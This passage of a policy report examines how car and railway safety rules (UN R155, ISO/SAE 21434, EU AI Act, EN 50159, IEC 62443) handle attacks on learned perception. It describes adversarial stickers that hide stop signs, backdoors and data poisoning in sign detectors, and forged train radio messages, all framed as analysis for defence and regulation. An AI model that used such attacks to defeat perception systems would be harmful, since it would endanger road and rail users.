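The countermeasures work much better against forged messages than against false light. A car can check the digital signature on a V2X message but has no such check for a stop sign. Controlling access to the car's electronics doesn't stop an attacker who never touches them. The annex's example of a manipulated sensor is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, so its drafters were probably thinking of people who tamper with their own vehicles.

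Annex 5 suggests that comparing data from different sources "could" help counter manipulated sensor data. The main text is stricter and requires the carmaker to find another countermeasure that works if a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient.

EU cybersecurity authorities interpret the list more broadly in the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), an EU-wide risk assessment. They treat sensor spoofing as explicitly covered and quote the phrase "manipulation of sensors and perception data" as if it came from the regulation, but the regulation doesn't contain it.

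The same assessment places adversarial attacks on automated driving functions among the top 14 of 107 risks and rates their impact "critical" and their likelihood "medium". The group knew of no recorded attack aimed directly at a vehicle's onboard AI, but warned that one would be hard to prove.

Another of the 14 is a hostile state altering a driving system during training so that it misbehaves in certain situations or on command. Regulation 155's list does not mention data poisoning. The closest entry covers hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack", and the listed countermeasure is to follow best practice in development. A carmaker might follow ordinary good practice and still miss a backdoor like the one in BadNets in a sign detector it bought. The NIS Cooperation Group concludes that type approval, which governments created mainly for traffic safety, does not do enough about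 suppliers under government pressure.

### A hidden stop sign in a risk assessment

Carmakers usually assess attacks through a threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports on its *UN R155* page that regulators at a 2022 workshop concluded that Regulation 155 had mainly had an effect by requiring these assessments, and that its threat list should not become a checklist. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to carry out a TARA. The made-up assessment below applies the standard to a driverless taxi and a sticker that hides a stop sign.

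The asset is the taxi's sign recognition, and the property to protect is its integrity, meaning that its output is correct. In the damage scenario, the taxi crosses a junction without stopping and hits another car. In the attack path, the attacker finds a pattern that causes a misreading, prints it, and sticks it on a sign along the taxi's route.

The assessor rates the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. Here the safety impact is severe because someone could die.

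The next step is to rate how feasible the attack is. One method in the standard adds up points for effort, much like the scoring that Darowski and colleagues used for railways. The table uses the standard's example point values for three ways of obtaining the sticker:

| Factor | Copy a published pattern | Test patterns on the same car model | Steal the carmaker's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (up to a week) | 4 (up to a month) | 17 (up to six months) |
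| Expertise | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 14 | 38 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | Very low |

In the standard's example scheme, a severe impact gives a risk of 5 out of 5 if the attack's feasibility is high, 4 if it is medium and 2 if it is very low. The carmaker then decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example with an insurer) or accept it. Here, it could reduce the risk by comparing the camera's output with a map of known stop signs, or avoid it by keeping the taxi away from junctions where the camera is the only source of information about the sign. Once the carmaker adds a protection, the assessor rates the risk again.

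Several parts of the method suit this attack badly. The points measure how much effort an attack takes but not whether it works. Copying a published sticker is by far the easiest option in the table, yet such stickers nearly always failed in the test on commercial cars described earlier. An assessor could therefore assign the highest risk to an attack that doesn't work on the car in question.

The middle column depends on how long the search takes. Nobody outside the company can know this without trying, because the carmaker doesn't publish its model. If the search takes five months instead of one, the total rises from 14 to 27 and feasibility drops from medium to very low. The carmaker could have a team attack its own car to measure the search time instead of guessing it.

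A score that correctly reflects how hard it is to find a working pattern may still mislead, because once somebody shares the pattern, anyone with a printer can use it. The score should therefore fall close to zero, which means high feasibility, but only after the pattern is public.

ISO/SAE 21434 also allows a simpler feasibility rating based only on how close an attacker must get. The rating is high for attacks over a network and very low for those that need physical access. An assessor might give the sticker the lowest rating because it is a physical object, even though anyone can walk up to a road sign.

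Whether the sticker belongs in the assessment is also a legal question, since nobody has broken into the vehicle. UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats "to electrical or electronic components", and the sign is neither electronic nor part of the car. A carmaker could therefore argue that stickers belong under ISO 21448, whose scope excludes cybersecurity threats. The broader reading, which includes stickers in the assessment, seems better because the regulation defines a vulnerability as any weakness of an asset that a threat can exploit, and a network that misreads a computed pattern has such a weakness.

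### What testing can an approval authority demand?

A carmaker must test its security measures before approval, submit documents describing the tests and their results, and make further material available for inspection. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, must then test a vehicle, alone or with the carmaker. The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker has not done "appropriate and sufficient testing" or has supplied too little information.

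An authority could therefore ask how a car performed against adversarial stickers and repeat some of the tests. But it only tests a sample of the measures, focusing on the risks that the carmaker's TARA rated as high. If the TARA scored the sticker attack as very low in feasibility, the authority may never try one, so weaknesses in the TARA can also affect what the authority tests.

At least once a year after approval, the manufacturer must report new attacks and confirm that its protections still work. If they don't, the authority can order the manufacturer to fix them. Cars must also log data that helps investigators analyse attacks. These logs could make sensor attacks easier to recognise afterwards if they contain enough of the original image or lidar data, not just a record that the car braked.

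Regulation 155 lets each approval authority set its own minimum performance levels. Before granting its first approval, an authority must upload these levels to a secure UN database, where other authorities have 14 days to comment. A country could therefore have a threshold for sticker attacks that people outside these authorities don't know about.

### Driverless cars under UN rules

Regulation 155 deals with cyberattacks on vehicles in general. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted rules specifically for driverless cars on 24 June 2026. The rules come in two forms because countries belong to different agreements.

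UN Regulation 185, which is for countries that apply the 1958 agreement, was not yet in force in early October 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, those countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States and China. Each member must write it into its own law before it binds any carmaker there. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

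The global regulation requires a safety management system, monitoring after sale, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The manufacturer must compile the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system can drive safely. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft uses this approach instead of a single "bright-line performance metric".

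A safety case could include attacks on sensors, and a careful authority would ask about them. But the manufacturer chooses much of the evidence, so two companies could test against very different attackers and both win approval. UN experts are still drafting a guide to the evidence the rules require. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request for a mandate to amend both regulations, with final proposals due by January 2029.

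The UK has identified another gap in Regulation 155, which makes carmakers manage risks from their suppliers but not from robotaxi operators, which are their customers. The new rules allow an operator to end automated driving remotely, so an attacker who broke into the operator's computers might send that command to its cars. In a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK wants carmakers to identify such risks and tell operators which security measures they need.

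### The United States and China

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no authority approves a model's cybersecurity before sale. No federal safety standard seems to cover cyberattacks on cars. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, offers voluntary guidance in *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022). It advises manufacturers to consider sensor manipulation, such as altered road signs and spoofed satellite and lidar signals. The guidance describes attacks on perception far more directly than Regulation 155's threat list does.

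NHTSA's stronger power is to order recalls when a vehicle has a safety defect. Security flaws have led to recalls before. The NIS Cooperation Group notes that a manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took remote control of the steering and brakes of one of its cars in 2015. A recall over a sticker attack would be harder to justify unless someone showed that the sticker made the finished car behave dangerously, and didn't only cause errors in its camera software.

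A binding 2025 rule from the US Commerce Department prohibits the sale of cars with certain connectivity or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The rule might keep out some deliberately planted weaknesses, but it does not address mistakes made by a trustworthy supplier's neural network.

China's standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, is mandatory. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and, from 2028, will also apply to types approved earlier. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system and a risk assessment. It also sets its own technical requirements and test methods for external connections, communications, software updates and data. The tests mainly cover intrusion and forged or altered data, and don't appear to cover stickers on signs or lasers aimed at a lidar.

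### The EU AI Act and Article 15

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no minimum success rate for these measures, but it calls on the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

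Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to cars only indirectly, because most of the Act's duties do not cover vehicles that need EU type approval. The Act amends the vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes type-approval rules for AI safety components. Carmakers will have to make their systems resist adversarial examples only when those rules require it. The Act treats trains in a similar way.

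Article 15 does apply directly to some AI in road-traffic management, because Annex III of the Act lists AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic as high-risk. A learned traffic-light controller might qualify as a safety component if its failure could endanger people, but its provider could argue that separate hardware prevents conflicting green lights and that a failure would only cause delays. A navigation app that suggests a slower route would probably not qualify. I-SIG, the signal system that a single false vehicle arrival could disrupt, might not count as AI under the Act because it uses a conventional algorithm.

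An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For uses in Annex III, including road traffic, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The NIS Cooperation Group's assessment predates the amendment and gives August 2027 for the rules on vehicle approval. Type approval does not yet include an adversarial test, so carmakers do not have to pass one even by the later date.

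### No common attack test

Regulation 155 contains no numerical threshold for robustness and no standard physical attack test, and the other standards and laws do not appear to provide either. ISO/SAE 21434 gives a method for rating an attack but sets no limit on how often a sign recogniser may fail under one.

In March 2025, WP.29 set up a working group on AI after the UK and Germany warned in a proposal that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how carmakers develop AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, has argued that vehicle testing should include AI-specific threats.

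The working group's early output catalogues risks and good practice but sets no requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft from May 2026 lists lack of robustness and data poisoning as risks. The group's papers for its June meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, show some disagreement about next steps. France asked to keep "adversarial input manipulation" in the table of risks. Germany and Japan proposed recommending that developers define test criteria and thresholds. The American carmakers' association AAPC wanted the document to support later decisions without pre-empting any regulation.

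A single pass mark has risks. If regulators published one standard sticker, carmakers could train their software to recognise that sticker but leave it vulnerable to others. Similarly, one of Mądry and colleagues' networks resisted a weak attack but not a stronger one. A fixed test could also encourage the checklist approach that regulators warned against in 2022.

But leaving everything to the manufacturer makes results impossible to compare. A workable compromise would be to standardize the test procedure but not the attack pattern. An independent team would get a set amount of time with the car and a stated level of knowledge about its software, then report how often its best attack changed what the car did. The number of runs would also matter. If each run is independent, a car would have to pass about 300 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the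 time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Passing three runs, the number per combination in the test on commercial cars, would show only that the attack succeeds less than about 63% of the time, at the same confidence level.

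## What do railway standards and laws require?

In Europe, the supplier of an interlocking or a train protection system must show that the system is safe before trains depend on it. European standards describe in detail how to do this for equipment faults and programming errors, but refer the supplier to separate cybersecurity standards for deliberate attacks. The industry has no accepted method yet for showing that obstacle detection that uses machine learning is safe.

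### Four safety standards

EN 50126 requires companies to manage a system's reliability, availability, maintainability and safety from its first concept to its disposal. EN 50129 covers signalling electronics and the safety case that a supplier must present for them. EN 50716 covers software, and EN 50159 covers messages between pieces of safety equipment.

Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A SIL 4 function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours on average, and a SIL 2 function less than once in a million hours. In a draft of EN 50159, train control data is a typical SIL 4 case, and automatic train operation is often SIL 2. The lower level makes sense for automatic train operation because ETCS can override it by applying the brakes.

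These rates cover faults but not attacks. The new edition of EN 50129, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), published in May 2026, adds text on cybersecurity but leaves the security requirements to other standards. The 2018 edition can stay in use until May 2029. According to EVS's *Railway applications* (2018), a page by Estonia's standards body, products that follow the 2018 edition still count as meeting the EU directive on rail interoperability until the Official Journal lists a replacement. A supplier can therefore still base its safety case on the 2018 edition, which has less text on cybersecurity.

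### Open and closed networks

EN 50159 is based on the assumption that safety equipment can't fully rely on the network that carries its messages. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026) lists a new edition, valid in Estonia from 1 September 2026. The draft text in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* (2025) classifies networks by whether the connected equipment is known and fixed, whether the network's physical characteristics are known and fixed, and whether the risk of unauthorised access is negligible.

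A closed network (Category 1) meets all three conditions. An open network is in Category 2 if it fails one of the first two conditions but the risk of unauthorised access is still negligible, and in Category 3 if that risk is not negligible. Railways increasingly connect signalling equipment to office networks for maintenance, and a railway that connects a closed network to any other network has to check all three conditions again.

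The draft reduces everything that can go wrong with a message to seven basic errors. The table adds an example and the usual defence for each:

| Message error | Example | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | An old permission to proceed arrives again | Sequence number or time stamp |
| Deletion | A speed restriction never arrives | Sequence number |
| Insertion | A train receives a message meant for another | Sender and receiver identifiers |
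| Re-sequencing | A restriction and its cancellation arrive in the wrong order | Sequence number or time stamp |
| Corruption | One digit of a speed limit changes | Safety code |
| Delay | A position report arrives too late to be useful | Time stamp or time-out |
| Masquerade | A forged message looks genuine | Cryptographic authentication |

A safety code, such as the checksum in the brake radio on American freight trains, detects accidental changes to a message but not forgery. A message authentication code also detects forgery because computing it requires a secret key.

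For Category 3 networks, EN 50159 requires protection against unauthorised access but leaves the details to cybersecurity standards. It does not protect against misuse by an authorised sender, such as a control centre that an attacker has taken over, so the safety case has to deal with that separately.

### A forged message to an automatic train

The security details come from IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. Alstom's *Towards the first railway cybersecurity international standard* argues that the series had not been proven on systems as mixed and widely distributed as a railway. The European specification CLC/TS 50701 adapts the series for railways. Work on it began in 2017 and it was published in 2021, according to Benoliel (2023), an Alstom engineer who led the international follow-up.

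A company first divides its system into zones, which are groups of equipment that need the same protection, and conduits, which are the links between them. It then assesses the risks and sets a target security level for each zone and conduit. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks with simple methods and few resources. Level 3 protects against skilled attackers who know industrial control systems and have moderate resources, and Level 4 against those with extensive resources and strong motivation. Security levels are defined by the type of attacker, unlike SILs, which are defined by an acceptable failure rate.

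Darowski and colleagues describe an onboard unit for automatic train operation that receives stopping points, speed profiles and platform data by radio from a trackside server. The unit can also control the doors. If an attacker forged a message that moved a stopping point 100 metres beyond the platform, ETCS would still keep the train within its movement authority, but the train might stop in the wrong place and open its doors there.

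The server and the onboard unit belong to different zones, and the radio link between them is a conduit. Outsiders can transmit on it, so EN 50159 puts it in Category 3 and treats the forged message as a masquerade. If the risk assessment sets a target of Level 3, these requirements apply, with the "SR" numbers taken from the system requirements in IEC 62443-3-3:

| Attack | Requirement | Effect |
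|---|---|---|
| Send a forged message | SR 1.6, authenticate every wireless user; SR 3.1, protect message integrity with cryptography | The train rejects the message |
| Replay a genuine message | EN 50159, sequence numbers and time stamps | The train rejects the message as old |
| Jam the radio link | SR 7.1, keep essential functions working during an overload | Limits the harm but can't prevent jamming |
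| Take over the server | SR 2.1, restrict what each user may do; SR 3.4, detect altered software | Makes the takeover harder |

SR 3.1 requires cryptography only when the target level is 3 or higher. At Level 2, the link must still authenticate its users, but a simple checksum might be enough to protect the contents of a message. A risk assessment that underestimates the attacker can therefore leave the link poorly protected even though it complies with the standard. If the attacker takes over the server, the train will accept false data from the server as genuine. The main protection would then be an independent check, such as comparing each stopping point with a map stored on the train.

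### Is IEC 63452 out yet?

The international standard IEC 63452 is due to replace CLC/TS 50701, but it doesn't seem to have been published. In 2023 Benoliel expected it in July 2025, but IEC's *Railway applications* (2025) shows that a draft didn't go out for voting until that August. The committee approved the draft to become a final draft in November 2025, according to IEC's *Railway applications* entry at the Serbian standards institute. DIN's *Railway applications* (2026) shows that Germany's public consultation on the text ran until 5 August 2026. The catalogue entry for the European version, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), gives a publication date of 15 February 2027.

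The new standard will make a European specification international. According to DIN, it aims to ensure that deliberate attacks can't reduce the reliability, availability, maintainability or safety of railway systems. Its security concepts still come from IEC 62443.

The draft also requires railway operators to keep an inventory of equipment, manage suppliers' security and plan how to keep services running after an attack. Each project needs independent security testers, a plan for handing over security duties, and a "cybersecurity case" that the system's owner approves. Security measures must not harm essential functions. For example, an expired key should not prevent a genuine emergency stop.

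### New radio, old balises

Today's ETCS radio messages already have some protection against forgery. The railway's own security layer adds a 64-bit authentication code to each one, so a random guess has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of being right. An attacker would have a better chance exploiting the outdated cipher or the handling of keys. Darowski and colleagues note that when staff deliver keys offline, it is unclear how the first secret gets into the equipment.

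FRMCS, the 5G-based successor, has authentication and encryption built in. It also uses TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, to secure messages all the way between the train and the trackside computer. A full transition will replace the old keys with digital certificates from a system shared by the whole sector. This should stop the forged stopping point in the example above. But the certificate system becomes a valuable target, because an attacker who could issue a valid certificate might impersonate any trackside computer.

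Replacing GSM-R with FRMCS will take years. The EU's 2023 signalling specifications included a first version of FRMCS, and the International Union of Railways has been aiming to have a version that railways can order around 2027. Suppliers have committed to supporting GSM-R until at least 2030. Many railways will have to run both networks, probably well into the 2030s, and trains that still accept messages over GSM-R will still be exposed to its weaknesses.

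FRMCS doesn't replace balises, which trains still need to determine their position even at ETCS Level 2. A balise beside an unguarded track is unlikely to meet EN 50159's condition that the risk of unauthorised access is negligible. But the standard doesn't apply to systems accepted before its release, and it applies to changes to them only as far as reasonably practicable. Railways can therefore keep using existing balises that lack authentication.

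### Why learned perception has no accepted proof

EN 50716 (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2023) replaced two older software standards, EN 50128 and EN 50657. Companies may still use the older standards until 30 October 2026, according to the Austrian edition (CENELEC, *Bahnanwendungen*, 2023). According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), EN 50128 accepted AI for tasks such as predicting faults but did not recommend it for functions above SIL 0, the lowest safety integrity level. EN 50716 still lists AI in its table of software architecture techniques. BSI notes that this entry is neutral for "basic integrity", the new name for SIL 0. AI is not recommended for SIL 1 to 4, so a developer who uses it at those levels must justify the choice.

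A draft amendment from April 2026, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. Much of the guidance concerns AI tools, including generative AI, that help engineers develop software. A tool that helps write tests is much easier to supervise than a neural network that detects people on the track.

Conventional assurance compares software with a written specification, step by step, but a trained network has no line of code that defines a person. Reviewers can therefore confirm that the training program works correctly without knowing whether the network will detect someone in a dark coat at dusk. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, points out that railways have no safety standard for AI-based perception and no generally accepted way to show that AI meets a safety integrity level (SIL). Lefebvre Renard and colleagues argue that without standards,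 nobody can judge an algorithm's compliance, and they recommend learning from aviation and the car industry.

### What safe.trAIn proposed

The German project safe.trAIn aims for perception that detects people and heavy obstacles as well, overall, as a driver does. Regional trains rarely encounter obstacles, so the project measures failures per encounter instead of per hour:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − detected / (detected + missed).

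The target is to miss about one obstacle in 100. Good test results alone would not be enough to reach it. The proposed safety case has five parts: a development process designed for perception, redundant detectors, evidence that the system gives the right answers for the right reasons, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service.

For the third part, engineers tested whether a network had learned the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail". The two concepts received identical scores, which Zeller interprets as a sign that the network was relying on something the images had in common. Such a network might do well in tests for the wrong reason. For the fifth part, the team developed a monitor that flags objects outside the conditions the system was designed for. It flagged a shopping cart and a signal box.

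The redundant design combines AI detectors with a lidar detector that uses no AI. In a made-up example, an AI detector and the lidar detector each miss 10% of obstacles. If their errors are independent and either can trigger the brakes, the pair misses 1% (0.1 × 0.1), which meets the target. If an attacker makes the AI detector miss every obstacle, the pair's miss rate rises to the lidar detector's 10%.

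The project's list of AI safety concerns includes lack of robustness and untrustworthy data sources, which relate to adversarial examples and data poisoning. But Zeller gives no separate target for performance under attack. An approval authority would need one, because average performance over ordinary scenarios can look excellent even if one printed pattern always works as an attack.

### The AI Act reaches trains indirectly

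Zeller describes AI-based obstacle detection as a high-risk application under the EU AI Act. But as with cars, the Act's detailed duties apply only through the sector's own rules under the rail interoperability directive (2016/797). These include the technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), which the EU's railway agency drafts and trains must meet. The duty in Article 15 of the Act to resist adversarial examples will therefore bind train makers only once a TSI or similar rule includes it.

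Existing TSIs have a procedure for "innovative solutions" that their requirements don't cover. A manufacturer explains how its design differs from the TSI, and the Commission can ask the railway agency for an opinion. Without a positive opinion, the manufacturer can't use the solution. This gives learned perception a possible route to approval, but the manufacturer would still have to propose the evidence.

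AI that reschedules trains may escape even this indirect route. The Act's list of high-risk uses mentions road traffic but not rail traffic.

### Duties of railway operators

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, applies to large and medium-sized train operators and infrastructure managers. They must manage risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers, and their top managers must approve the measures. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. For the most important companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many were late.

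In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates railway cybersecurity through temporary directives that it keeps renewing. Directive 1580-21-01E, for higher-risk freight railroads, runs from January 2026 to January 2027. Its first version, issued in December 2021, required each railroad to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents within 24 hours, write a response plan and assess its weaknesses. A companion directive, first issued in 2022, requires railroads to separate their office and control networks, monitor them and install security patches.

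These rules fit attacks on networks better than attacks on perception. An operator can report a forged radio command if it finds the message in its logs. But staff may record an attack on a train's camera as a false detection and so not report it, as with cars. Athar and colleagues treat how to tell attacks from technical faults as a separate research question.

### Quick patches and slow approvals

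Attackers may start using a security flaw within days of it becoming public. The remedy on an office computer is a prompt update, but updating a signalling computer can invalidate part of its safety case, so engineers have to analyse the update's effects, repeat tests and sometimes seek new approval. The flaw stays open during this work, but installing the patch too early could introduce a dangerous error.

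According to Genorma's *EN 50716:2023* (2023), the software standard's maintenance clause is the only one that applies to minor changes, so a small patch need not go through the whole development process again. The engineers still have to show that the change is minor.

Another solution is to keep security functions separate from safety functions. The draft of EN 50159 allows protection against unauthorised access to be placed outside the safety equipment, provided that safety techniques check it. A railway could then replace an outdated cipher without changing the software that controls the brakes. Separation looks like the best approach for communication links, but it doesn't help when the flaw is in the safety software.

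If a railway can't install a patch yet, it can block the vulnerable connection or turn off remote access. The draft of IEC 63452 allows such compensating measures. The companion TSA directive requires a plan for them when a patch would seriously disrupt operations. These measures can give the railway time for the safety work, but they may cut off a connection that staff need for maintenance.

Automated testing could shorten the delay. The safe.trAIn team built a pipeline that detects changes, retrains the model, evaluates it and runs verification tests before releasing it. The same approach could work for conventional patches, although a person would still have to decide whether the tests cover what changed.

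Retraining is the hardest case. If someone publishes a pattern that hides people from a train's camera, the developer can train the network to resist it, but this may change how the network responds to every other image, so it would be hard to call the change minor. Until the new version is approved, the railway may have to run trains more slowly or put drivers back in the cab.
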